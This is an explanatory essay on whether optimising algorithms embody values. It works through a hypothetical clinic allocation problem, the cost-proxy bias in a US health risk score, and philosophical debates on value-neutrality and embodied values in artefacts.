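# Do optimising algorithms embody values, and can oversight bring moral questions back into automated decisions?

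## What is an optimising algorithm, and what would it mean for one to have values?

An optimising algorithm is a procedure that searches a set of allowed options for the one that scores best on a stated numerical measure. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) trace the prominence of optimisation to the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union began using it to plan wood production, the allocation of air forces and other activities under tight budgets. Companies now use it to plan delivery routes, choose investments and target advertisements, and much of machine learning depends on it.

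An optimising algorithm's results carry some authority because the chosen option is the best one by the given measure, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Critics reply that whoever picked the measure had to decide what matters. Some writers add that the algorithm itself embodies values, while others hold that only its makers and users have any. Governments and companies have human reviewers, auditors and occasionally panels of citizens oversee automated decisions, partly in the hope that these people will ask whether a decision ought to stand as well as whether the system computed it correctly. All of this is hard to assess because "the algorithm has values" can mean several different things.

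### The parts of an optimisation problem

An optimisation problem has a decision variable, which is the quantity the optimiser may choose. It has an objective function, the numerical measure that the algorithm tries to make as large or as small as possible. Usually it also has constraints, conditions that every acceptable solution must meet, whatever they cost on the objective. The engineers Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, their course on the subject, write the general problem like this:

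minimise f₀(x), subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m and gᵢ(x) = 0 for i = 1, …, p

Here x is the decision variable (often a long list of numbers), f₀ is the objective function, and the f's and g's below it are the constraints. Maximising a function is the same as minimising its negative.

A small invented case will show how the parts fit together. A clinic has 100 appointments to divide between two districts, North and South. One appointment prevents 0.10 hospital admissions on average in North and 0.08 in South. Write n for the number of appointments that go to North and s for the number that go to South. These are the decision variables, and the problem is:

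maximise 0.10n + 0.08s, subject to n + s ≤ 100, n ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

The solution sends all 100 appointments to North and prevents 10 admissions. Sending them all to South would prevent 8. Each appointment moved from South to North raises the number of admissions prevented by 0.02, so the total is highest when South has none left.

The size of the difference between the districts does not affect this answer. If an appointment in South prevented 0.099 admissions, North would still get all 100. The problem includes nothing about the people of South except the figure 0.08, so the solution would be the same if they had no other doctor within reach or had also gone without appointments last year.

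Boyd and Vandenberghe describe a division of labour in which "you articulate what you want" and an algorithm then decides on x. In the clinic's case, choosing x is trivial. For many larger problems it is not, and the most anyone can do is find a good solution without knowing how far it falls short of the best. "Optimising" therefore describes the procedure's purpose, which it does not always achieve.

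### Training a model is also optimisation

Machine learning has the same mathematical form as the clinic's problem, although its aim is to find a pattern in data rather than to choose between actions. The decision variables are the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, and the objective function is a measure of error called the loss.

The simplest case is fitting a straight line, y = b + mx. *Supervised learning as loss minimization*, a course page from the Swiss technical university EPFL, gives an example with three data points, (0, −1), (2, 4) and (2, 3). No such line can pass through both points at x = 2, so every candidate makes some error. The method of least squares takes each point's vertical distance from the line, squares it, and picks the intercept b and slope m that make the average of the squares as small as possible. Here, the best line passes through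 −1 at x = 0 and through 3.5, halfway between the other two points, at x = 2. Its intercept is −1 and its slope is 2.25. The errors are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the average of their squares is about 0.167.

The three points in the course's example are synthetic, generated from a process whose true average follows a line with slope 2. On these points, the true line has an average squared error of about 0.333, which is higher than the fitted line's. A user of the model wants small error on future data. Nobody can compute that error in advance, because the process behind real data is usually unknown, so the training procedure minimises error on past data instead. The loss is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Even in this three-point problem with no moral content, the line with the lowest loss is not the line that would best predict new data on average.

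Larger models change the scale and method of search, but the problem has the same form. In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), a philosophy of science paper, Sterkenburg uses the example of an early neural network that learned to read handwritten digits from US postcodes. The network took an image of 16 by 16 pixels and produced a label from 0 to 9. A procedure called gradient descent adjusted the network's parameters step by step, each time in the direction that reduced the error.

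Sterkenburg uses the case to separate two things that people call "the algorithm". The learning algorithm takes in data and produces a model, and the trained model then classifies new images. The two are easy to confuse, and Sterkenburg points to another philosopher, Biddle, who appears to move from one meaning to the other within a single section. A real clinic might have both, plus an allocation rule. The learning algorithm would fit a model to past records, the model would supply the figures 0.10 and 0.08, and the allocation rule would turn those figures into appointments. Someone who says that "the algorithm" neglects South could be complaining about any of the three.

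### Four claims in one sentence

The word "values" is no clearer than "algorithm". For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. Many use people's preferences as a proxy. The researchers decided to check for definitions only after a first pass, when they saw how few papers had one.

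The philosophy of science offers a better vocabulary, because philosophers in the field have argued for decades about whether scientists' choices are value-laden, meaning that they involve a judgement about what is good, right or important as well as about what is true. Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, distinguished different ways a value can bear on a choice. In Sterkenburg's version, which applies the distinction to machine learning, a value can be a cause of a choice, a good in the world that the choice affects, or a reason for the choice. A reason can be motivating, if it moved the person to act, or justifying, if it would justify the act. Ward's example is a politician who votes for better healthcare benefits for the elderly because he owns a nursing home company and will profit. The profit is his motivating reason, while the reason he gives in public, that existing care is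 unequal and deficient, is a justifying reason.

With this in hand, "the algorithm has values" breaks up into four claims.

Saying that an algorithm has values can mean that people's values shaped its design. Perhaps the clinic's managers chose to count prevented admissions because they care about crowded wards. The programmer who wrote the code may not share that concern, or even know of it. Ward's later handbook chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, gives a parallel. A mother who wants to save money lists the ten cheapest dogs at the shelter, and her son picks the cutest of the ten. Her thrift influenced his choice but was not part of his motive. Ward leaves open whether motives are themselves causes. The answer matters little for an algorithm, because values that motivated a design choice and values that influenced it in other ways can both count as values that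 shaped the design.

It can also mean that the algorithm affects things people value. The clinic's allocation changes who stays out of hospital, whether or not anyone intended it to. If a clerk had typed the two figures in the wrong order, so that South received everything, no one's values would explain the result, but it would still matter to the residents of both districts.

A different claim, about justification, is that one can defend the algorithm's rule only by appeal to values. Someone in South asks why the district gets no appointments. "Because this division prevents the most admissions" is a true answer, but it defends the division only to a person who also accepts that appointments should go where they prevent the most admissions, which is a judgement about what is important. This claim differs slightly from Ward's own category. On Ward's account, a choice is value-laden in this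 sense only if a value succeeds in justifying it. The claim about algorithms is that any defence would have to cite a value, whether or not the defence was good.

Finally, the sentence can mean that the system holds values as an agent does, so that North's patients, or the number of admissions, matter to it. Sterkenburg sets this possibility aside. He takes the claim that an algorithm is value-laden to be about its engineers' choices, and adds "whatever that might mean" when he mentions choices of the algorithm itself. Optimising is not enough to make something an agent with values. Boyd and Vandenberghe list several things that people model as solving optimisation problems, including a person who maximises expected utility, an organism that maximises its reproductive success, and the currents in an electrical circuit, which minimise total power. They call all of these models very crude except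 the last, so the description fits best for circuits, which nobody is tempted to say have values.

These claims can be true or false independently of each other, so people easily talk past one another. If one person says that the clinic's program has values, meaning that it leaves South worse off, and another denies it, meaning that a few lines of arithmetic do not care about anybody, both are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, something similar happens in the academic literature, where calling technologies "moral agents" is often a rhetorical way to insist that they are not morally neutral. The entry warns that this conflates being value-laden, shaping what people do, and meeting the criteria for moral agency.

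### Why a description does not settle what ought to happen

A normative question is about whether someone ought to do something, who that should be, and on what grounds. Examples are whether the clinic should send every appointment to North, whether admissions are the right thing to count, and who has the standing to decide. A descriptive question is about how things are, such as how many appointments went to North, how many admissions that prevented, or which line of code produced the result.

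The classic statement of the gap between facts and values comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. He complained that writers on morals move without comment from sentences joined by "is" to sentences joined by "ought", a deduction that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading was that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises, a thesis that R. M. Hare and others call Hume's Law. Scholars still argue over whether Hume meant anything so general. On one rival reading, he meant that people cannot get the ideas of virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval. On this reading, once people have those ideas, they may well reason from facts to particular moral conclusions.

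On either reading of Hume, the clinic's standard does not come from the figures. On the strict reading, "the clinic ought to adopt this division" does not follow from "this division prevents the most admissions" without a further premise about what clinics ought to do. On the looser reading, a manager might move directly from the figures to the conclusion, but only by drawing on moral ideas the manager already had.

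Laufer and colleagues change "maximise" to "minimise" in an optimisation problem to show that the word "optimal" does not supply it either. With that change, the clinic's program would leave all 100 appointments unused and prevent no admissions, and this answer would be optimal in the same mathematical sense as the first.

Claims about what someone values are descriptive. One example is the historical fact that the managers cared about crowded wards. Another is that people in South value their health and lose by the allocation, though anybody deciding what to do would want to know this. Even if someone proved that an AI system held values of its own, we would still have to ask whether those values were good or whether anyone should act on them. Only the claim about justification deals directly with the normative question, because it concerns what a person would have to argue to answer it.

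### Which of the claims people dispute

Hardly anyone denies that people's values shape the design of algorithms in use, or that these algorithms affect things people value. Sterkenburg considers both claims trivially true of machine learning, except for algorithms that are purely academic abstractions, because real projects begin when someone decides a problem is worth solving and end with consequences in the world. Finding out which values shaped a given system, and at which stage of its design, can still take work. People also disagree about whether values that come from designers thereby belong to the artefact. According to the value-neutrality thesis they do not, because only the uses of technology have moral value, not the technology itself. Most philosophers of technology now reject this thesis.

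The claim about justification is disputed, at least in its general form. The philosopher Johnson argued in 2024 that values enter the step by which a learning algorithm goes beyond its data, so no machine-learning algorithm could be free of them, even in principle. Sterkenburg, who examines this argument, thinks some of its reasoning is too quick and that designers often have reasons concerned only with truth and accuracy. He agrees, though, that other value judgements inevitably come in when they build a real system.

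The sharpest disagreement is over whether an AI system can hold values as an agent does. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* argues that current systems have acquired preferences but have no inherent values, because natural selection never shaped them to survive and reproduce. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems (2025)* argues that values are not exclusive to humans and that AI agents can "internalize" them through design and interaction. Philosophers also disagree about agency. List thinks some AI systems could in principle become moral agents, while Nyholm treats AI systems as tools or collaborators under human direction.

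## Where do value judgements enter when a decision becomes an optimisation problem?

The clinic example started with two figures, a limit of 100 appointments and an instruction to maximise. In a real clinic, somebody has to turn a waiting list and patient records into a problem of that form, and somebody has to act on the answer. Laufer and colleagues divide this work into four stages, which they call the life cycle of an optimisation. In modelling, people write down the decision variable, the objective and the constraints. Measurement supplies the numbers, computing finds a solution, and in application an organisation carries it out. The stages form a cycle because each round of decisions changes what is measured in the next.

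At every stage somebody chooses between options, but not every choice is a value judgement. A rough test is whether two people who agreed on all the facts, including what a computer can solve, could still have good reason to choose differently.

### What is up for decision, and what counts

Value judgements can enter through the choice of decision variable, which determines the options a model can compare. The clinic's problem covers only how to divide 100 appointments. Its solution cannot include hiring another nurse or running a bus from South, because neither is a variable. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a regulator's fine, which a model can reduce to a single dollar amount although real fines result from a long process of bureaucracy and argument. Some staff-planning models treat workers' time as something a manager may allocate freely, so anyone who uses one has accepted a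 view of what employers may do with employees before calculating anything.

Value judgements also enter through the choice of objective. The clinic counts prevented admissions, but it could have counted prevented deaths, or the number of people who see a doctor at least once a year. It could also have used several objectives. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, concedes that the objection to using a single objective is "certainly valid", since real problems involve conflicting aims. It still uses one because beginners learn the basic ideas more easily that way, which is a good reason when teaching but does little to justify a single objective in a clinic.

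What the modeller leaves out also matters. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The equations would be the same whether the modeller did not know about the conditions or knew and ignored them, so an investigator would need other evidence to tell which.

Software now does part of this modelling. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) presents a system that takes a user's ambiguous description of a problem, uses context to correct errors, and asks for clarification where the description is too thin, before moving on to the mathematics. It is designed to recover the problem the user intended. In an older line of research, which the paper reviews, analysts and stakeholders work out together what the problem is. The difference would matter in the clinic example, because a manager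 who had never thought about South would have no intention about it for the software to recover, and the software would not ask the residents of South, since they are not its users.

### A goal or a limit

Modellers who agree that two things matter must still decide which one to maximise and which to treat as a limit. Laufer and colleagues describe a city that can provide transport in two ways. It can contract private companies, which maximise profit subject to conditions such as a certain level of service to low-income neighbourhoods, or it can set up a public agency, which maximises access subject to a budget. Both arrangements involve access and money, but a company has no reason to run more buses to poor neighbourhoods than its contract requires, while the agency adds service until its budget runs out.

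The agency does not necessarily serve every poor neighbourhood better. If it maximises total access, it may put all its buses where most people live and leave a remote estate with none, which the contract would have ruled out.

Constraints must be met, but they give no reason to prefer one permitted option to another. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, a developer must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats, and the most profitable building will tend to include exactly that number. Objectives have the opposite fault of setting no limit on how far an aim is pursued. A car company that put safety above everything would build a car that never moved, so it makes more sense for the company to treat safety as a limit on its other aims.

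The clinic's managers could reserve 40 appointments for South by adding the constraint s ≥ 40. The solution is then 60 for North and 40 for South, which prevents 0.10 × 60 + 0.08 × 40 = 9.2 admissions instead of 10. If they reserved 39, the total would be 9.22. Each reserved appointment therefore means 0.02 fewer admissions prevented. This amount is the constraint's shadow price, which is how much the best achievable score would change if the managers loosened the constraint by one unit.

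The limit of 100 appointments also has a shadow price, which is five times as large. One more appointment would go to North and prevent another 0.10 admissions. With eight more, the clinic could keep South's 40 and still prevent 10 admissions. South's share therefore conflicts with the total only as long as everyone treats the 100 as fixed, and someone has usually chosen a limit like that when setting a budget.

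The managers can learn from the shadow price what they give up by keeping the reservation. Whether the reservation is worth 0.8 admissions depends on why they made it. Someone who thinks the people of each district have a claim to some care, however efficiently the clinic could use the appointments elsewhere, might well keep it even if the figure were twice as high.

### Weights and curves

The managers could also express their concern for South in the objective, by multiplying South's admissions by a weight w and maximising 0.10n + 0.08ws. If w is below 1.25, all 100 appointments still go to North. At 1.25, an appointment adds the same amount to the objective in either place, so every division of the 100 ties. Above 1.25, they all go to South. A manager who feels that South matters somewhat more and raises the weight from 1 to 1.2 therefore does not change the allocation, while raising it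 to 1.3 leaves North with no appointments. No weight makes 60 and 40, or any other mixture, the only best answer.

A fixed weight commits the managers to a fixed rate of exchange between the two districts. *Why Do We Need Travel Behavior Theory in the Age of AI?* (2026) says more generally that a weighted sum treats goals as fully exchangeable. It also describes an alternative, which is to keep one goal as the objective and turn the others into constraints. With N goals there are N ways to do this, and the paper, which is about predicting travellers' choices, recommends checking which one best fits the observed data. A clinic deciding what it ought to do cannot choose this way, because data on past allocations would show only what it used to do.

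*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) pairs constraints with complying with norms, and objectives with promoting values, but notes that each can be recast mathematically as the other. For example, a modeller can turn a constraint into an objective by minimising violations of it. Suppose the managers drop the reservation and instead subtract 0.03 from the score for every appointment by which South falls short of 40. Moving one of those appointments to North adds 0.02 to the score but subtracts 0.03, so the best split is still 60 for North and 40 for South. Any penalty above the shadow price would give the same result.

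The two versions can give different results when the figures change. If an appointment in North prevented 0.15 admissions, moving one there would prevent a further 0.07, which is more than the penalty, and South would get nothing. Under the reservation, South would still have kept its appointments. A person who chooses the penalty accepts that a large enough gain would justify breaking the rule, even if nobody expects that to happen.

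The same difference affects analysts who work backwards from people's decisions. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision making* (2026) tries to infer from a production planner's past plans how much weight the planner gave to aims such as total return and production time. If the planner was following a rule instead, a model made only of weights has the wrong structure, and the researchers expect it to explain the plans poorly. An analyst who saw the clinic's 60 and 40 and assumed a weighted sum would have to conclude that the managers' weight was exactly 1.25, a number they never chose.

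To get a mixture without a quota, the managers can bend the objective. They might maximise the sum of the square roots of each district's prevented admissions:

maximise √(0.10n) + √(0.08s), subject to n + s ≤ 100, n ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

A square root rises more and more slowly, so the first admission prevented in a district adds 1 to the score, while the tenth adds only about 0.16. The score is highest when the last bit of capacity adds the same amount in both districts, since otherwise the managers could raise the score by moving some capacity from one to the other. This means 0.10/n = 0.08/s, so North gets 1.25 times as many appointments as South, about 55.6 against 44.4. This division prevents about 9.1 admissions in total.

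Someone who adopts this objective holds that preventing an admission matters more in a district where the clinic has prevented few. The square root is only one way to set how much more. Using logarithms instead gives each district 50 appointments. If the managers maximise the smaller of the two districts' totals, South gets more appointments than North, because each appointment prevents fewer admissions there.

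| What the managers maximise | North | South | Admissions prevented | Moral attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total admissions prevented | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | Each prevented admission counts the same, wherever it is |
| The same total, with 40 appointments reserved for South | 60 | 40 | 9.2 | South has a claim to a minimum, whatever it costs North |
| A weighted total, with South's weight above 1.25 | 0 | 100 | 8.0 | An admission in South matters more, at a fixed rate |
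| The sum of square roots | 55.6 | 44.4 | 9.1 | Further gains matter less where the clinic has already achieved more |
| The smaller of the two districts' totals | 44.4 | 55.6 | 8.9 | The district that gains least comes first |

The facts about the clinic are the same in every row. None of the five objectives accounts for how ill or poor the districts were to begin with, and some moral views may be impossible to express as an objective.

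### The judgement inside a proxy

All of these answers assume the figures 0.10 and 0.08. Those figures come from the measurement stage, where Laufer and colleagues distinguish deciding what to measure from deciding how to measure it. A model of public transport may represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. A delivery company can avoid measuring speeds and traffic lights by assuming a fixed fuel efficiency for its trucks, but this introduces some error.

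Optimising can make such errors worse. Laufer and colleagues cite research on investment portfolios in which the assets with the highest expected returns were systematically those with the largest measurement errors, so the optimiser put too much money into assets whose returns were mismeasured. In the clinic, if North's 0.10 was high only by chance because it came from a handful of records, the optimiser would allocate all 100 appointments on the basis of that error.

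More is at stake when nobody can measure what matters and a proxy has to stand in for it. The best-known case comes from a study that Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan published in *Science* in 2019. They examined a commercial risk score that US health systems use to choose patients for programmes of extra help with complex illnesses. The score predicted each patient's future health-care costs. According to *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, an article from Mullainathan's business school, Chicago Booth, patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. Those between the 55th and the 96th might qualify, depending on what their doctor thought.

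The score predicted costs well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a research foundation's summary of the study, reports that at the threshold for automatic selection Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients were less likely to receive treatment, so the health system spent less on them than on White patients who were just as ill. The score therefore ranked Black patients too low for their needs.

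Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those whom the score selected automatically. To estimate the share without the bias, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share rose to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from that calculation, not from a corrected score. The calculation also rests on a value judgement that equally ill patients should have an equal chance of help.

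In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Obermeyer (2024) explained that developers predicted costs because health datasets record them but contain no variable called "future health needs". The 2019 study had called this choice reasonable up to a point, because sicker patients do tend to cost more. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that the measure would have passed a conventional validity check. But ranking patients by cost treats people who need care and cannot get it as if they needed less care. Making the prediction more accurate would not have fixed this, because the algorithm already predicted cost accurately and the problem was using cost to measure need.

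Whether cost was the wrong thing to predict depends on what the score was for. Some hospitals have contracts that make them bear part of the financial risk of their patients' care, and if a hospital wanted only to find its most expensive patients, cost would not have been a proxy. UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the product, made a similar defence. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) quotes the company's statement that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is true, but the complaint was about using cost to decide who gets help, not about the model's accuracy.

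The company also argued in its defence, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, that the score was meant to be one of many pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. This argument has some force for patients with mid-range scores but less for those with the highest, whom the score selected automatically. New York's regulators told the company to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it.

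### What happened to the score

In private, the developer was more cooperative than its public statement suggests. It repeated the analysis on national data from more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Chicago Booth, then worked with the researchers on a different target. NIHCM reports that when they combined predicted costs with the predicted number of chronic conditions, the excess of illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 per cent, so a better target was available in the same kind of records.

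*Augmentation or erosion?* reports industry estimates, cited by Obermeyer's team, that tools of this class are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. In his 2024 testimony, Obermeyer told the senators that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He proposed that a developer whose algorithm predicts costs should not be allowed to sell it as a predictor of "health risks" or "health needs", as many did. Developers could still choose to predict cost, but buyers would at least know about the choice.

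Later researchers found that the target also affects which inputs a model should have. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the study's data to train two models to predict costs. One used all 150 available predictors, while the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects who has access to care, so a model without it has to rely on signs of illness. An engineer who judged the models only on how well they predicted costs would have had no reason to prefer the smaller one.

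Other work has tried to make the choice of target easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a tool for comparing possible targets on a small sample. The test used 1,024 patients and three targets: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. Such a tool can help a developer find the target with the least racial bias, once the developer has decided to choose on that basis.

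### Solving the problem and acting on the answer

Value judgements seem least likely to enter at the computing stage. Many problems are too hard to solve exactly, so modellers relax them, replacing them with easier ones that often allow solutions the original ruled out. The square-root problem above, for example, allows 55.6 appointments, which no clinic can hold. Rounding is harmless here, because the best division in whole appointments is 56 and 44.

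An approximation algorithm leaves the problem unchanged and returns a solution that may fall short of the best. Good ones guarantee a minimum score, such as 90 per cent of the maximum. For the clinic's original problem, that means at least 9 prevented admissions, which any division giving North between 50 and 100 appointments would achieve. The guarantee covers only the total, so South could get 50 appointments or none, a large difference for the people there. Laufer and colleagues' main worry about this stage is that people call such a solution optimal without reporting the guarantee or the relaxation.

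Applying a model involves choices that never appear in its equations. Someone has to decide whether the model fits the situation well enough to use, and Laufer and colleagues note that the right decision is sometimes not to use it. Someone also has to decide what action each score should lead to. The 97th percentile cutoff was one such choice, and it determined how many patients got help and which errors the programme would risk.

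Repeated use adds another problem, because each decision affects the data available for the next. Laufer and colleagues cite studies of PredPol, a policing product that used historical crime data. Such a system directs police to neighbourhoods where they have recorded crime before, the police then record more crime there, and the new records feed the next prediction. Similarly, if the clinic sends South no appointments this year, it will learn nothing new about what appointments do there, and next year's allocation will depend on the old figure of 0.08. The clinic can either set some appointments aside to keep learning, which would mean more admissions, or accept the risk that the figure is wrong. The model of a single year's allocation does not include that choice.

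### Which choices are technical?

Some of this is ordinary technical work. The conditions n ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0 express no moral attitude. They are needed because, as *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* notes, nothing is "obvious" to a computer. Without them, the solver could assign 200 appointments to North and −100 to South and report 12 prevented admissions. Once someone has decided to count admissions, the number that an appointment prevents in North is also a matter of fact, even if the estimate is uncertain.

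The available data force some choices and only narrow others. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a diabetes model trained on doctors' diagnoses. The model underestimates risk for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, because people who see a doctor less often are less likely to be diagnosed. The paper acknowledges that data collection often heavily limits what a designer can do about this. Sometimes no better label exists. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) points out that a decision-maker may need to know how ill a patient would be in other circumstances, while records contain only how ill patients actually were. Choosing a different label from those records cannot completely solve this problem. The developer of the risk score, however, had to use some proxy but did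 not have to use cost.

Computability can similarly rule out the objective that everyone would prefer in a large routing problem, and nobody is to blame for that. It doesn't justify the choice of objective in the clinic, where every version in the table can be solved by hand. Even in hard problems, several workable formulations usually remain, and the choice among them needs another reason.

Setting the reservation for South, its weight and the shape of the curve requires value judgements, because people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about them. So does choosing the target of a risk score, even when the target is a measure of health rather than cost. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, studied 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low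 incomes. Some clinics ranked patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Others switched to ranking them by how much care management was likely to reduce that risk. When the researchers applied both rankings to the same patients, the top thirds overlapped by only 20.4 per cent. Ranking by risk favoured people with many chronic conditions, while ranking by benefit favoured people with newer diagnoses and problems such as a refused prescription.

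The clinics that ranked by benefit had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than the roughly 187.5 the researchers would have expected. There are reasons to doubt the size of this effect, since the researchers did not assign clinics at random and all but one of them worked for the company that ran the programme. Also, the 2,845 patients the programme engaged account for only about 64 of the 92.4, so some of the difference arose among people who never completed a meeting with a care manager. Even if the whole effect is real, the choice of ranking depends on what a manager values. One who wants as few hospital visits as possible should rank by benefit, but one who thinks the sickest people have the first claim on help could accept every number in the study and still rank by risk.

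## Are the values in the algorithm, or only in the people who make and use it?

Suppose the clinic's managers and programmers never meant to harm South. They wrote a formula to reduce hospital admissions, and the program now sends every appointment to North. Many people would call that program unfair. According to the value-neutrality thesis, this isn't literally true, because only the program's uses can have moral value. Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates the thesis with a knife, which one person may use to commit murder and another to peel an orange for a starving person.

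The thesis has more support outside philosophy than within it. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Her example was GPS, which was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Explicit arguments for the thesis are rare, and critics usually answer the one that the philosopher Joseph Pitt made in a 2014 chapter called "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill".

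### Looking for a value in a blueprint

Pitt argues that if artefacts (things people make for a purpose) contained values in any interesting sense, we could find those values by examining the artefacts, and that we cannot. Pitt imagines the blueprint of a road bridge and asks where the value is. Someone might point to the height of the arch, but that is a number, and the blueprint has many others, such as the depth of the roadbed. Pitt finds no values in the finished bridge either, since it consists of stone and pavement, and asks what colour its values are and how much they weigh.

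Someone who read every line of the clinic's program would likewise find the numbers 0.10, 0.08 and 100 and an instruction to maximise, but no preference for North.

Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, of a kind that motivates action. He points out that people see different values in the same object. A university's president may see its football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career. Pitt accepts that engineers make value judgements, such as when they decide how sure they must be that a cheaper way of casting a concrete ceiling is safe. But he thinks it is trivial to say that technology involves values in this way, because all human decisions do.

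The answer depends largely on how values are defined. If values are endorsements, no bridge could have one, because only people endorse things. Miller complains that this definition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Heyndels adds that a value such as fairness or loyalty is what a person endorses, not the act of endorsing it.

Miller also attacks the first premise, arguing that an artefact can have values that people fail to detect. City benches with high bars between the seats stop homeless people from sleeping on them, but most passers-by never notice what the bars are for. Heyndels thinks this misses Pitt's point, and seems right. Pitt requires only that somebody could find the value, and anyone could do so by thinking about the bars for a minute.

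Heyndels prefers to attack the second premise. Pitt looks for values among physical properties such as colour and weight, but a thing's function is not among those properties either. You can't tell from a hammer's physical properties that it is a bad hammer unless you also know what hammers are for. Describing something as an artefact requires mentioning its function and somebody's intentions. Researchers have ordinary methods for finding these out. For example, historians study what a planner meant to do, and sociologists study what an object does for a group, even if no member is aware of it.

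This is a good answer to the question about colour and weight. An inspector at the clinic who reported only arithmetic would have left out that the program allocates appointments. But a defender of neutrality can accept this and reply that the inspector has learned about the purposes of people, namely the managers.

### The low bridges of Long Island

Pitt chose a bridge because of Langdon Winner's famous 1980 essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" Winner, a political theorist, argued that Robert Moses, who planned much of New York's road system, had the bridges over the Long Island parkways built unusually low so that buses could not pass under them. Black residents who depended on public transport would then have been unable to reach the beaches. The bridges would keep people out without guards, even after Moses had left office.

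Winner distinguished between a type of technology and a particular example of it. Bridges in general don't exclude people, even if the ones he discussed did. Similarly, someone can object to the objective function in the clinic's program without objecting to optimisation itself.

The story is disputed. Winner relied on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and in 1999 Bernward Joerges challenged Caro's evidence, as did Woolgar and Cooper in a separate article. Miller takes no side and treats the story as true for the sake of argument. Heyndels points out that the case does not have to be real, because Pitt holds that artefacts cannot have values, and one possible artefact with values would refute him. That would not show that every artefact has values, so the clinic's program might still be neutral.

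The history matters instead because much of the dispute is about what Moses intended. If the bridges did keep buses out but Moses was thinking only about cost, people who would still call the bridges racist need to explain how an artefact can have a value that nobody intended. They need the same explanation to call the clinic's program unfair.

### Values that designers intend

Van de Poel and Kroes argued in 2014 that an artefact embodies a value when its designers made it for the sake of that value and, because of this, using it tends to promote the value. Their example is a sea dike. Dikes are built for safety from flooding, so a working dike embodies safety. A kitchen knife may help keep a cook healthy, but its designers made it for cutting, so it does not embody health.

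Van de Poel (2020), in *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, extends the account to AI and distinguishes three kinds of value. Intended values are those the designers had in mind, realised values are those that actual use brings about, and embodied values are both intended and realised, provided that people use the system properly. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, however much its designers cared about it. A single fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car embodies danger, since misuse or a freak event might have caused it. One practical advantage of the account is that an assessor can look for embodied values before anyone has been hurt, whereas realised values show up only in operation.

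Van de Poel counts the people who run an AI system and the rules they follow as parts of the system, along with the software. The system as a whole can embody a value if it promotes that value because of some part that people designed to promote it. He applies the same two conditions to rules. The Dutch rule of driving on the right, for example, embodies traffic safety. A clerk with a pencil could follow the clinic's allocation rule, so if that rule embodies a value, it does so whether or not a computer applies it.

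On this account, the clinic's program embodies the value of preventing hospital admissions, because the managers wanted that and the program achieves it. It does not embody unfairness to South, because nobody designed it to be unfair. Van de Poel discusses a similar case, in which a recommender system built to serve customers keeps trapping them in filter bubbles. He admits that it may seem mistaken to deny that this system embodies a disvalue (a negative value, such as disrespect). He answers that when a harm occurs systematically, the designers eventually acquire an obligation to redesign the system, and until they do, it fails to embody the corresponding positive value. So the clinic's program would lack fairness without embodying unfairness, but this distinction does not change how the program treats patients in South.

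Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, largely accepts two objections that the philosopher Michael Klenk has raised to the account. One is about knowledge, since nobody can observe a designer's intentions directly, and two designers can make physically identical things for different purposes. If a second clinic copied the program line by line because its managers disliked the people of its own southern district, then on this account the second program would embody a disvalue and the first would not, although no test of the code could tell them apart.

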